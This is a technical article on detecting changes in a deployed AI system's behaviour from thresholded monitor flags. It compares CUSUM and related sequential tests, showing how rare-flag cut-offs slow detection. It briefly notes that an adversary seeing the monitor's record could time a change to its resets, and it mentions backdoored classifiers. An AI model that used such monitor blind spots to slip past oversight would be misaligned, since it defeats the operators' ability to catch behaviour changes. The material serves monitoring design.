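# Detecting changes in an AI system's behaviour from thresholded and binary monitoring signals

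## What a monitor knows when it sees only flags

Change detection is the branch of statistics that uses a stream of observations to detect when the process producing them has changed. It began in factories, where inspectors measured parts coming off a line to decide when a machine had gone wrong. Operators of AI systems have much the same problem. A language model that used to behave well may behave differently because its developer updated it, the documents it draws on changed, or its users found new ways of asking.

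When a model is in daily use, a second program, usually a classifier, gives each output a score that rises with, for example, how harmful the output looks. The monitor compares the score with a fixed cut-off and records a flag of 1 if the score passed it and 0 if it did not. The monitor then discards the score, so an output that barely passed the cut-off looks the same in the record as one that far exceeded it. The record is a long string of zeros with a few ones. The operator wants to know whether this string shows a change in the model, how long it takes to do so, and how much sooner the discarded scores would have shown it.

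### Why monitors keep so little

A flag usually exists to trigger an action, often a review by a person, and a reviewer needs a yes or a no. Saving disk space is a poor explanation for keeping only flags, because a score takes up a few bytes, far less than the text it describes. Human attention is scarcer, and this affects where the cut-off is set. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) describes a classifier that picks out relevant news articles for staff at Insecurity Insight, a humanitarian organisation, to read. The developers first chose a low cut-off so as to miss few relevant articles. When they added a large new source of news, they estimated that the same approach would raise the weekly reading from 46 articles to 951, so they tuned the cut-offs again. The classifier sorts news rather than a language model's outputs, but in both cases the number of people available to read flagged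 items helps to decide the cut-off, and nobody in that process asks which cut-off would best reveal a change.

Privacy is another reason. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has agreements with some business customers not to store their prompts or the model's outputs, except where it needs to for legal reasons or to combat misuse. It does keep the results of its safety classifiers, but the policy does not specify whether those results are graded scores or binary verdicts, a difference that matters for what follows. Stricter terms apply to the company's most capable models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, text from these models must be stored for 30 days unless the customer joins a newer scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under that scheme, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the logs in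 their own cloud storage. Automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

Microsoft sells access to language models together with filters for harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, its text classifier rates severity from 0 to 7 and, on request, merges neighbouring levels to return only four. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists what a customer receives with each output of a deployed model. The customer gets one of four severity levels and a note of whether the filter acted for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but gets only true or false for attempts to subvert the model through the prompt. An outside auditor using the same interface would presumably see no more than that.

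A quantiser is a rule that maps a score to one of a few values. Microsoft's four levels are one example. A cut-off is a quantiser with two values, the fewest that can carry any information.

### One bad output, two versions, or a change

People who look at flags may want to know different things, and a method that works for one purpose can fail badly for another.

Flags are most often used to decide whether a single output should reach the user. Research on auditing often works case by case too. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), for instance, studies classifiers that someone has secretly trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the text. It addresses whether to accept a particular input, and leaves it to other tools to determine whether the model has been compromised.

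A developer choosing between an old model and its replacement has a different problem, because neither version changes during the comparison. The developer can set the number of prompts in advance, run both models on them, count the flags and do one statistical test at the end. If the monitor flags 1% of one version's outputs and 2% of the other's, the developer needs about 2,300 prompts per version, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

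A running system produces one continuous record of outputs, with no marked point dividing it into two sets to compare. A change may come at any time or never, and the operator has to decide after every output whether to wait for more. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" In Xie's formulation, each interaction yields one monitored score, and the monitor raises an alarm when a statistic computed from all the scores so far exceeds a level chosen to control false alarms.

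Whether an output is harmful is a separate question from whether the system has changed. A model that gives harmful answers at the same rate as before has not changed, even though each of those answers is bad. If the share of flagged outputs doubles from 1% to 2%, the system has changed, although 98 outputs in 100 still pass without a flag. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges a related gap in the safety checks OpenAI already runs for customers whose data it does not keep. Those checks evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks may become visible only across several.

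### The terms of the problem

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, reduce the problem of detecting a change in a running system to a random process, a change point at which its statistical properties change, and a decision maker who watches the process and tries to notice the change. The baseline is the distribution of scores or flags before the change point. If a monitor keeps only flags and the system's outputs do not influence one another, the baseline is a single number, the flag rate, which is the probability that an output gets a flag.

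Two quantities measure how well a monitor does. The detection delay is the number of outputs between the change point and the alarm. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of outputs before the alarm sounds when nothing has changed; older books call it the average run length. Both are needed, because a monitor could eliminate delay by always sounding its alarm at the first output, or eliminate false alarms by never sounding it. Theorists therefore fix the mean time to false alarm and look for the shortest delay it allows.

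A monitor can base its decision on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly each observation points towards a change. The ratio is the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before. If the flag rate rises from 1% to 2%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. Each absence is therefore very weak evidence of no change, but at these flag rates 98% to 99% of observations are unflagged.

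For independent outputs the likelihood ratios multiply, and it is easier to take logarithms and add. The average log likelihood ratio per output after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the rate at which evidence of the change accumulates. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the rise from 1% to 2%, the calculation takes two lines:

| Observation | Probability before | Probability after | Log likelihood ratio | Probability after × log ratio |
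|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.6931 | 0.01386 |
| No flag | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01015 | −0.00995 |

The last column adds up to about 0.0039 nats per output. After a hundred outputs from the changed system, the log likelihood ratio has risen by 0.39 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1, too weak to act on. After a thousand outputs it has risen by 3.9, or about 50 to 1. Strong evidence that the flag rate has doubled takes on the order of a thousand outputs because flags are rare both before and after the change.

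If the system has not changed, weighting the two log ratios by the old probabilities, 0.01 and 0.99, gives an average of about −0.0031 per output. The sum drifts downwards under the baseline and upwards after the change, so a monitor can add up the evidence and announce a change when the total reaches a preset value, the alarm level. Much of the literature uses "threshold" for both the alarm level, which applies to accumulated evidence, and the cut-off, which applies to the score of one output.

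### Why testing every day goes wrong

Suppose an operator counts each day's flags and tests every evening whether the count is higher than the baseline would explain. At the 5% level, the test gives a false alarm on an average of one in twenty days when the system's behaviour hasn't changed. Most people accept that rate for a single comparison, but if the test is repeated daily and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is better than even within two weeks and about 99% within ninety days.

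If the daily tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − (1 − α)^n, where α is the test's false-alarm probability on one day. For any α above zero, this approaches 1 as n grows, so a stricter test only delays the false alarm.

A strict alarm threshold can also miss real changes. Suppose a service produces 500 outputs a day with a baseline flag rate of 1%, or five flags on an average day, and its operator raises an alarm at twelve or more. Chance alone produces such a day about once in 190 days, which means a roughly 85% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the flag rate doubles, the average day has ten flags, but the rule catches the change on only about three days in ten. Because the operator judges each day separately, four consecutive days with 10, 11, 9 and 11 flags would all pass, even though they total 41 flags where the baseline predicts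 20. At the baseline rate, chance would produce an excess that large in fewer than one in ten thousand four-day stretches.

Veeravalli and Banerjee trace this weakness to the control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories. These charts treat each measurement separately from earlier ones, so they can be very slow to reveal small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across observations.

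Carrying evidence forward is not enough, however, if the operator keeps using the ordinary test. Suppose that each evening the operator tests the entire record since launch instead of just the latest day. These tests overlap heavily, so the formula above no longer applies and false alarms build up more slowly. But given enough time, random fluctuations in the growing record will exceed any fixed significance bound, even if the system never changes. A 5% test has a 5% false alarm rate when the operator decides in advance when to look and looks only once. Looking every evening and stopping at the first significant result, which statisticians call optional stopping, makes false alarms more likely. Xie raises the same concern about repeatedly prompting language models and selectively using their outputs.

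A monitor that runs indefinitely and can raise an alarm will normally raise a false one at some point. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that when the change point is fixed but unknown, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined, which is why the theory uses the average time until one occurs. The operator has to choose how often false alarms are acceptable. A reasonable rate for illustration is one per ten million outputs, or about one every hundred days for a service with 100,000 outputs a day.

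### A shift of half a standard deviation

The loss from keeping only flags is easiest to calculate in a simple case. The scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Their mean is 0 until the change point, when it jumps to 0.5 and stays there. The monitor knows both distributions in advance and is allowed one false alarm per ten million outputs.

Hardly any of this is true of a real deployment. Many classifiers return numbers between 0 and 1, which can look roughly normal only after rescaling. Conversations depend on what came before them, and nobody knows beforehand what a changed system will look like. The simplified case is still useful because we can calculate the delay for any way of recording the scores, so differences between monitors come from the recording alone.

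The shift is modest, and the two bell curves overlap so much that it is impossible to tell from a single score which one produced it. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot an even smaller shift, from a mean of 0 to a mean of 0.1 with the same variance, and the change point is impossible to find by eye. Their algorithm raises an alarm when the probability that a change has already happened reaches 0.8, and it needs about 500 observations after the change to detect it. That alarm rule is not set to the standard of one false alarm per ten million, so this delay shows how hard small shifts are to detect but is not a benchmark here.

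Suppose three monitors receive the same stream of outputs. The first keeps every score. The second flags scores above 0, so its flag rate starts at 50% and rises to about 69% after the change. The third flags scores above 2.33, a cut-off that an operator with a small review team might choose, and its flag rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. The third monitor's flag rate more than triples, while the second's grows by less than two fifths. But the third also has far fewer flags, so it is not obvious which of the two will raise an alarm first, or how far either will lag behind the monitor that keeps every score.

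## Deciding one observation at a time, 1945 to 1998

The mathematics for deciding after each output whether to stop or wait for more began with an easier problem, in which the system stays in one of two known states throughout the test and the tester wants to know which. Tartakovsky, Nikiforov and Basseville (2014), in *Sequential Analysis*, trace the modern theory to the statistician Abraham Wald. He adapted the likelihood ratio test of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which uses a sample of fixed size, to take observations one at a time and stop once the evidence favours one state strongly enough.

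### Wald's test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The test requires two hypotheses that each give every observation a definite probability. For a stream of flags, the hypotheses could be that the flag rate is 1% and that it is 2%.

The tester starts a running sum at zero and adds the log likelihood ratio for each output. A flag adds 0.693 and an unflagged output subtracts 0.010. The tester keeps taking outputs until the sum reaches one of two stopping levels, one above zero and one below. The tester then concludes that the rate is 2% if the sum reached the upper level, or 1% if it reached the lower.

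The stopping levels follow from the error rates that the tester will accept. Let α be the probability of concluding 2% when the rate is 1%, and β the probability of concluding 1% when the rate is 2%. Wald's approximations are

upper level = log((1 − β)/α), lower level = log(β/(1 − α)).

If the upper level is log A, every sequence of flags that ends the test there is at least A times as probable at a rate of 2% as at a rate of 1%. The probabilities of these sequences add up to 1 − β if the rate is 2% and to α if it is 1%, so 1 − β must be at least A times α. Wald set the upper level by treating this inequality as an equation, and the same argument gives the lower level. The result would be exact if the sum always landed on a level, but a single flag can carry it up to 0.69 past the upper one. The approximation errs on the safe side. With both error rates set at 5%, the levels are +2.94 and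 −2.94, and neither true error rate can exceed 5.3%.

A test with these levels can end quickly. We can conclude that the flag rate is 2% if five of the first 56 outputs are flagged, or that it is 1% if none of the first 290 or so is flagged. Each flag offsets about 68 unflagged outputs.

Wald also found a way to calculate the average number of outputs the test needs. The sum's expected final value equals the average contribution of one output times the expected number of outputs. If the rate is 2%, the sum finishes near +2.94 in 95% of tests and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so its expected final value is about 2.65. Each output contributes 0.0039 on average, so the test needs about 680 outputs on average. If the rate is 1%, the sum falls by an average of 0.0031 per output, and the test needs about 850 on average.

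A test that fixes its sample size in advance needs about 1,550 outputs for the same error rates, and it has to take all of them even if the first few hundred are enough to decide. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's can need fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The result holds only on average, so an individual run can last longer than 1,550 outputs. It also doesn't cover rates between the two hypotheses. If the flag rate is really about 1.44%, the sum has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test takes about 1,230 outputs on average to reach an arbitrary conclusion.

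### From testing to watching

The SPRT is a poor monitor because it assumes that all its observations come from the same distribution. If an operator ignores the lower stopping level and keeps the sum running, it drifts down to about −31 after 10,000 outputs at the baseline flag rate of 1%. If the flag rate then doubles, the sum takes about 8,000 outputs to climb back to zero. The delay in detecting a change therefore grows with the length of time the system has behaved well.

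An operator could instead start a new test each time the old one reaches the lower level, which indicates that nothing is wrong. This removes the accumulated deficit but causes too many false alarms. At the baseline rate, a test lasts about 850 outputs and one test in twenty falsely indicates a rate of 2%, so there is a false alarm about every 17,000 outputs. A service with 100,000 outputs a day would have about six a day. The operator can make false alarms rarer by raising the upper level, but also has to decide where to set the lower one.

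Shewhart's control charts, which date from the 1920s, compare each measurement separately with a fixed limit. If each measurement is a single flag, the rule can only raise an alarm at every flag or never raise one, so an operator has to count flags in batches to use it. The rule can be applied directly to scores, but it is slow to detect small shifts. In the earlier example, where the mean score moves from 0 to 0.5, the limit must be 5.2 standard deviations above the old mean to allow one false alarm per ten million outputs. After the shift, a score passes that limit about once in 770,000 outputs. Shewhart's charts remain popular because they are simple and detect large shifts well.

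Page's CUSUM of 1954 amounts to a series of SPRTs with the lower stopping level at zero. If W is the current value of the sum, the monitor updates it after each output by the rule

new W = max(0, W + log likelihood ratio of the new output),

and raises an alarm when W reaches the alarm level. The table below follows a short stretch of flags, with the ordinary running sum alongside the CUSUM.

| What happens | Ordinary sum | Lowest value so far | CUSUM |
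|---|---|---|---|
| 40 outputs without a flag | −0.406 | −0.406 | 0 |
| A flag | 0.287 | −0.406 | 0.693 |
| 25 outputs without a flag | 0.033 | −0.406 | 0.439 |
| A flag | 0.726 | −0.406 | 1.132 |
| 150 outputs without a flag | −0.796 | −0.796 | 0 |

In every row, the CUSUM equals the ordinary sum minus the lowest value that sum has reached. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that this is the same as measuring, for every possible change point, how strongly the outputs since then favour a change, and keeping the largest result. The monitor therefore doesn't need the time of the change as an input. It also doesn't need to store past outputs, because the current value of W contains everything it will use from them.

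If the alarm level is log T, the mean time to false alarm is at least T. For one false alarm per ten million outputs, the alarm level is 16.1, and the sum needs at least 24 flags to reach it. At the doubled rate of 2%, the sum gains 0.0039 per output on average and reaches the alarm level after about 4,100 outputs. Those outputs contain about 82 flags, compared with 41 at the baseline rate. A service with 100,000 outputs a day would get its alarm after about an hour.

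The CUSUM is slower than the SPRT, which needed about 680 outputs to recognise the same 2%. Most of the difference comes from the stricter limit on false alarms. The SPRT could be wrong one time in twenty because it ran only once, whereas the CUSUM has to run through millions of ordinary outputs without raising an alarm when flags cluster by chance.

### Shiryaev's version

In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev instead treated the change point as random, with a fixed small probability ρ that the change occurs at each step if it hasn't occurred already. The monitor tracks the probability p that the change has happened. At each step, it first raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ to allow for the possibility that the change has just occurred. It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new output, as Bayes' rule requires.

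Suppose p is 10% and ρ is too small to matter in a single step. A flag doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, so p rises to 18%. An output without a flag lowers p to about 9.9%. The operator raises the alarm when p passes a chosen value. If that value is 99% and the assumptions are right, the probability that the alarm comes before the change is at most 1%. Shiryaev proved that no other rule with the same probability of false alarm has a shorter average delay.

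The difficulty is ρ. An operator rarely knows how likely a system is to change in the next minute, although one who knows when the developer releases updates does know something. The theory that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe isn't confined to a constant ρ, so it could place more of the probability on those dates. If the operator has no such knowledge, one option is to let ρ shrink towards zero. This leads to the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, whose statistic R follows the rule

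new R = (1 + R) × likelihood ratio of the new output.

R adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, while the CUSUM keeps only the largest. This makes R useful for showing why an alarm level of log T is safe. Under the baseline, the likelihood ratio of an output averages 1, so R grows by 1 per output on average. If the monitor stops when R reaches ten million, it will have seen at least ten million outputs on average. The largest term in a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the sum, so the CUSUM reaches log(10,000,000) no earlier than R reaches ten million, and its false alarms are at least as rare.

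### How short the delay can be

Page designed the CUSUM to be practical and had no proof that it was the best possible rule. Such a proof would first need a definition of "best" for a change point that is unknown and has no assigned probabilities, because a rule that does well for a change at output 1,000 may do badly for one at output 50,000.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, scored each rule by the largest average detection delay that could arise from any change point and any history of observations before it. Among rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least T, Lorden looked for the one with the lowest score.

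The CUSUM is slowest to detect a change that comes when the sum is at zero, the lowest value it can take. If recent flags have already raised the sum, it has less far to rise before the alarm. Because the sum starts at zero, simulating a change at the first output is enough to measure the worst-case delay.

Some statisticians thought Lorden's criterion too pessimistic, since it gives full weight to histories that almost never occur. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985), kept the worst change point but averaged over the histories that would not already have set off an alarm, and constructed an almost optimal rule for this criterion. Veeravalli and Banerjee recount a later interpretation by George Moustakides in which an adversary picks the moment of the change. Lorden's criterion measures the delay when the adversary can see the observations, and Pollak's measures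 it when the adversary knows only how the monitor performs on average. Someone trying to misuse an AI system would be the first kind of adversary if they could see the monitor's record and wait for the sum to return to zero. Seeing the record would not increase the CUSUM's worst-case delay, which is the same under both criteria.

Lorden's analysis produced the central result of the subject. If T is the mean time to false alarm and D is the KL divergence, then for large T

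least possible worst-case delay ≈ log T / D.

The CUSUM attains this delay. Its alarm level is log T, and after the change its sum rises by D per output on average, so it takes about (log T)/D outputs to reach that level. Proving that no other rule could do much better is harder.

Lorden derived this limit from the optimality of Wald's SPRT. Tze Leung Lai developed a more direct argument in 1998, which Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch. If a rule averages at most one false alarm per T outputs, there must be some moment at which, if no alarm has sounded yet, the chance of a false alarm within the next m outputs is at most m/T. Otherwise, false alarms would come too often. If the system changes at exactly this moment, the log likelihood ratio grows to about m × D over the next m outputs. Because the rule depends only on the outputs, any pattern of outputs that sets off the alarm is then at most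 about e^(mD) times as probable as it was under the baseline. The chance of an alarm within m outputs is thus at most about e^(mD) × m/T. When T is very large, this chance is tiny until m gets close to log T / D.

In the example with full scores, where D is 0.125 and log T / D is about 129, an alarm within 65 outputs is about 3,400 times as probable after the change as before it. The chance of a false alarm in 65 outputs was at most 65 in ten million, so the chance of a true alarm is about 2%. Lucky runs of high scores make the real chance greater, but Lai's proof shows that such runs stop mattering as T grows.

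Lorden had shown only that the CUSUM's delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. If an operator wants one false alarm per thousand outputs, no rule has a smaller worst-case average delay than a CUSUM tuned to that rate. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known.

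Lai removed the assumption of independence, but the optimality in his result is again only approximate. In his version, each log likelihood ratio depends on everything the monitor has seen so far. If the average of these ratios converges to a constant after the change, that constant replaces D, and an extended form of the CUSUM reaches the limit under both Lorden's criterion and Pollak's. This matters for language models, whose outputs within a conversation are not independent. To use the result, an operator would need to know how each output depends on the ones before it, both before and after the change. Even the simple CUSUM requires knowing in advance what the flag rate will be after the change, and methods that don't need this became prominent later.

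### The law applied to scores and flags

In the running example, where the mean score rises from 0 to 0.5, the log likelihood ratio of a score x is 0.5x − 0.125, so a score of 1 adds 0.375 to the CUSUM and a score of 0 subtracts 0.125. The KL divergence is half the square of the shift, or 0.125 nats per output. Dividing 16.1 by 0.125 gives a delay of about 129 outputs, which is less than two minutes at the service's 100,000 outputs a day. A Shewhart chart with the same mean time to false alarm took 770,000 outputs.

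This can't be compared directly with the 4,100 outputs for flags, because a mean shift of 0.5 and a doubling of the flag rate are different changes. A fair comparison requires applying a cut-off to these same scores, and the result depends on where the cut-off is.

Under this law, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, so stricter false-alarm requirements add little delay. The delay is also inversely proportional to the KL divergence, which for small shifts grows with the square of the shift, so small changes take much longer to detect. The table gives the delays the formula predicts.

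| Change | One false alarm per million | Per ten million | Per hundred million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score rises from 0 to 0.5 | 111 | 129 | 147 |
| Mean score rises from 0 to 0.25 | 442 | 516 | 589 |
| Flag rate rises from 1% to 2% | 3,500 | 4,100 | 4,700 |
| Flag rate rises from 1% to 1.5% | 12,600 | 14,700 | 16,800 |

In each column, false alarms are ten times rarer than in the column to its left, and the delay is longer by a fixed number of outputs, log 10 divided by the KL divergence. That is about 18 outputs for the larger shift in scores and about 590 for the doubled flag rate. An operator whose reviewers are tired of false alarms can usually accept this extra delay in exchange for far fewer of them.

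In this formula, halving the shift in the mean score multiplies the delay by exactly four. Halving the increase in the flag rate multiplies the delay by about 3.6, because the flag rate also affects how much the count fluctuates. Changing the alarm level does not remove this effect. A monitor that allows one false alarm every million outputs takes 442 outputs to detect the smaller shift in scores. That is three times as long as a monitor that allows one every hundred million takes to detect the larger shift.

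### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula log T / D becomes accurate as T goes to infinity, but at one false alarm per ten million, T is not always large enough. The formula ignores how far the sum overshoots the alarm level, the time lost when the sum resets to zero, and the fact that an alarm level of log T is higher than necessary.

The caution matters most when the evidence is weak. At the baseline flag rate of 1%, the CUSUM on flags stays at zero for about 100 outputs until a flag arrives, then typically takes about 220 more to return to zero. In each such cycle, the chance of reaching the alarm level of 16.1 is about 0.8 in ten million. Because each cycle lasts about 320 outputs, the mean time to a false alarm is about four billion outputs. An operator who wants one false alarm per ten million outputs can lower the alarm level to about 10.1, which cuts the delay in detecting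 a doubled flag rate from about 4,100 outputs to about 2,400.

The same correction for full scores reduces the delay from 129 to about 104, a much smaller proportional change. The simple formula exaggerates the delay more when each output carries less evidence, so it tends to overstate the advantage of graded scores over rare flags. Its two main lessons still hold after the correction. A tenfold stricter requirement adds the same constant to the delay, and halving the shift in scores multiplies the corrected delay by about 3.6.

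Errors in the other direction are possible too. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's procedure for a shift in the mean from 0 to 1, with a 1% chance of the change at each step. When the probability of a false alarm was about six in a million, the average delay was 27.6 observations, while the simplest formula gives about 24. A more refined formula they tested, which allows for the overshoot, predicted 30.2, within 10% of the simulated delay. When the probability of a false alarm was 12%, the refined formula predicted a delay of 10.3 and the simulation gave 6.9.

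According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, approximations of this kind are usually not very accurate when false alarms are frequent or moderately frequent. Numerical solutions work well there but become very slow when false alarms are rare. Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay (2012), in *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, compared the CUSUM with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure on normal data whose variance is proportional to its mean, and judged the approximations reasonable to excellent in the cases of practical interest. For an actual deployment, it is sensible to use log T / D for a first estimate and then set the alarm level by simulation, which takes very little computing for a stream of independent flags.

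A more basic objection to T is that it is an average, so a false alarm can come much sooner. The waiting time for a false alarm from a CUSUM is close to exponential, so with a mean of ten million outputs, the chance of a false alarm within the first million is roughly one in ten. At 100,000 outputs a day, that is the first ten days. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, argue that many users care more about the chance of any false alarm during the period they are watching. They also replace the average delay with a delay that the monitor exceeds only with a small, chosen probability.

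Their solution keeps Page's sum but raises the alarm level in proportion to the logarithm of the number of outputs so far. This can keep the chance of any false alarm below, say, 1%, however long the monitor runs, but it makes detection slower. With one of the settings they allow, the alarm level after ten million outputs is about 24.7 instead of 16.1, and the delay on full scores is about 200 outputs instead of 129.

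## What reducing a score to a flag costs, 1977 to 1999

A flag depends only on the score and the cut-off, so a monitor of scores can copy any monitor of flags. The best monitor of scores is therefore at least as fast as the best monitor of flags. The formula log T / D gives the detection delay, where T is the mean time to false alarm and D is the KL divergence, which measures the evidence per output. T is the same for both monitors, so if a flag carries half as much evidence per output as the score behind it, the delay doubles.

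### Why a flag cannot carry more evidence than its score

By the data-processing inequality, a summary of an observation, such as a flag, cannot have a larger KL divergence than the observation. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, state the inequality for a family of measures of the distance between two distributions.

Let f0(x) and f1(x) be the probability densities of a score x before and after the change, and let p0 and p1 be the two flag rates. For each output that the changed system produces above the cut-off, a monitor of scores adds log(f1(x)/f0(x)) to its sum, while a monitor of flags adds log(p1/p0). Over these outputs, f0(x)/f1(x) averages exactly p0/p1. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so log(f0(x)/f1(x)) averages at most log(p0/p1), and therefore log(f1(x)/f0(x)) averages at least log(p1/p0). On average,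 then, the monitor of scores adds at least as much for each flagged output as the monitor of flags does. The same argument works for the unflagged outputs, and combining the two groups in their proportions gives the inequality.

In the running example, the mean score rises from 0 to 0.5. With a cut-off at 0, every flag adds 0.324 to the sum, whereas a score of 3 would have added 1.375 and a score of 0.1 would have subtracted 0.075. After the change, the flagged scores would have added 0.380 on average, so using flags instead of scores lowers the sum by an average of about 0.056 per flagged output. Each unflagged output subtracts 0.483, whereas its score would have subtracted 0.446 on average, so the sum falls by about a further 0.037 per unflagged output.

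Reducing a score to a flag loses no information about a change if the likelihood ratio is constant among flagged scores and constant among unflagged scores. This happens when the change moves outputs across the cut-off without changing the distribution of scores on either side.

Lorden's limit also applies to flags, so to first order no rule that uses only flags can have a worst-case delay shorter than log T divided by the flags' KL divergence. *Quickest Change Detection in Parametric Models With 1-Bit Measurements* (Xie and Cardone, 2026) shows that the same limit, calculated with the best cut-off's divergence, holds even if the monitor can move the cut-off after every output.

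### The share of evidence that a cut-off keeps

For a small shift in a normal mean, we can calculate the loss by hand. Let d be the shift, c the cut-off, φ(c) the height of the standard normal density at c, and Q(c) the probability of a score above c before the change. Q(c) is then the baseline flag rate. The shift raises the flag rate by about d × φ(c). When two flag rates are close together, their KL divergence is approximately the square of their difference divided by 2 × Q(c) × (1 − Q(c)). The KL divergence of the full scores is d²/2. Dividing one by the other cancels the shift and leaves

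share of evidence kept ≈ φ(c)² / (Q(c) × (1 − Q(c))).

This share is greatest at c = 0, where it is 2/π, or about 64%. A monitor with the best cut-off therefore needs about 1.57 times as many outputs as one that uses the scores. The share falls to 44% when the cut-off is at one standard deviation, 13% at two and 1.5% at three.

Engineers know the formula from work on cheap radio receivers that record only whether a signal is above or below a reference level. *Performance Analysis for Channel Estimation with 1-bit ADC and Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2017) derives it for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For small shifts, the KL divergence is half the Fisher information times the square of the shift, so a cut-off keeps the same share of both. *Gridless Parameter Estimation for One-Bit MIMO Radar with Time-Varying Thresholds* (2019)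 gives 2/π as an upper bound on that share and describes the loss as at least 2 decibels. *Line Spectrum Estimation and Detection with Few-bit ADCs* (2023) finds that, for weak signals, the loss is smallest when the reference level is zero and grows rapidly as the level moves away from zero.

Tantaratana and Thomas (1977), in *Quantization for Sequential Signal Detection*, designed quantisers for Wald's SPRT and compared the test's performance on quantised and original data. They tried quantisers that minimised the average number of observations without a signal, the average number with one, or the maximum average. Which of these they minimised made little difference to performance.

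*On sequential sign detection of a constant signal* (1977), by the same authors, studies a cruder detector that records only whether each observation is positive or negative, which is a cut-off at 0. It shows that a sequential test on these signs needs considerably fewer observations on average than the best fixed-size test on the full data. Our formulas give the same result. With error rates of 5%, a fixed-size test on full scores needs about 10.8/d² observations and the SPRT about 5.3/d² on average. Keeping only the signs raises the SPRT's average to 8.3/d², which is still 23% below the fixed-size test because the SPRT can stop early.

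### The running example solved

A shift of half a standard deviation isn't very small, so the table uses the exact KL divergence for each cut-off. The allowed false-alarm rate is still one per ten million outputs. The last column includes the correction that reduced the full-score delay from 129 to 104, and its figures for flags are rounded.

| What the monitor keeps | Flag rate before | Flag rate after | Nats per output | Delay by log T / D | Corrected delay |
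|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | – | – | 0.1250 | 129 | 104 |
| Flag, cut-off at 0 | 50% | 69% | 0.0752 | 214 | 170 |
| Flag, cut-off at 0.4 | 34% | 54% | 0.0796 | 203 | 160 |
| Flag, cut-off at 1 | 16% | 31% | 0.0696 | 232 | 180 |
| Flag, cut-off at 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.0289 | 557 | 390 |
| Flag, cut-off at 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.0177 | 912 | 600 |
| Flag, cut-off at 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.0046 | 3,480 | 2,000 |

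The monitor with its cut-off at 0 detects the change much better than the one at 2.33, even though its flag rate rises by a much smaller proportion. In a hundred outputs after the change, the cut-off at 0 produces about 19 more flags than usual, nearly four times the standard deviation of the baseline count. The cut-off at 2.33 produces 2.4 more, less than two and a half times its standard deviation. Flags are so rare at this cut-off that even a large relative increase can be hard to distinguish from chance.

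For a shift of half a standard deviation, the best cut-off is close to 0.4, but any cut-off from 0 to 1 keeps at least 55% of the evidence. The best cut-off rises to about 0.8 for a shift of one standard deviation and about 2.4 for a shift of three, and it keeps about 64% of the evidence in all three cases. Xie and Cardone note that it generally has no simple formula but is easy to find numerically. Cut-offs further out lose much more evidence, though less than the small-shift formula suggests. With a shift of half a standard deviation, a cut-off at 3 keeps 3.7% of the evidence, not the 1.5% the formula gives, because the shift more than quadruples the flag rate there.

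Reviewers can read only a limited number of outputs, so operators tend to choose cut-offs like those in the bottom rows. A cut-off that picks out rare bad outputs for review is therefore usually poor at detecting a general shift in behaviour.

How much this matters depends on the traffic and the size of the shift. At 100,000 outputs a day, even the delay of 3,480 outputs in the last row lasts only about 50 minutes. But if the mean score rises by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the corrected delay is about 6,700 outputs (under two hours) with full scores and about 210,000 outputs (about two days) with a cut-off at 3.

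### When only the highest scores change

A general shift is the least favourable case for a high cut-off. Suppose instead that a model starts giving a certain kind of harmful answer but otherwise behaves as before. The share of scores above 2.33 doubles from 1% to 2%, and the distribution of scores on each side of 2.33 stays the same.

This change meets the condition under which a flag loses nothing, so a cut-off at 2.33 is as good as the full score. Both detect the change after the delay already calculated for a doubled flag rate, about 4,100 outputs by the simple formula and 2,400 after correction. A cut-off at 0 is now a very poor choice, because the flag rate rises only from 50% to about 50.5%. The delay is then 316,000 outputs by the simple formula and about 103,000 after correction, which is a full day's traffic for the larger service.

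An operator who can keep only one flag and doesn't know which change to expect has a reason to prefer the high cut-off. By the simple formula, detection with a cut-off of 2.33 instead of 0 is about four times slower for the general shift but about 77 times faster for the tail change. These ratios depend on the two changes chosen here.

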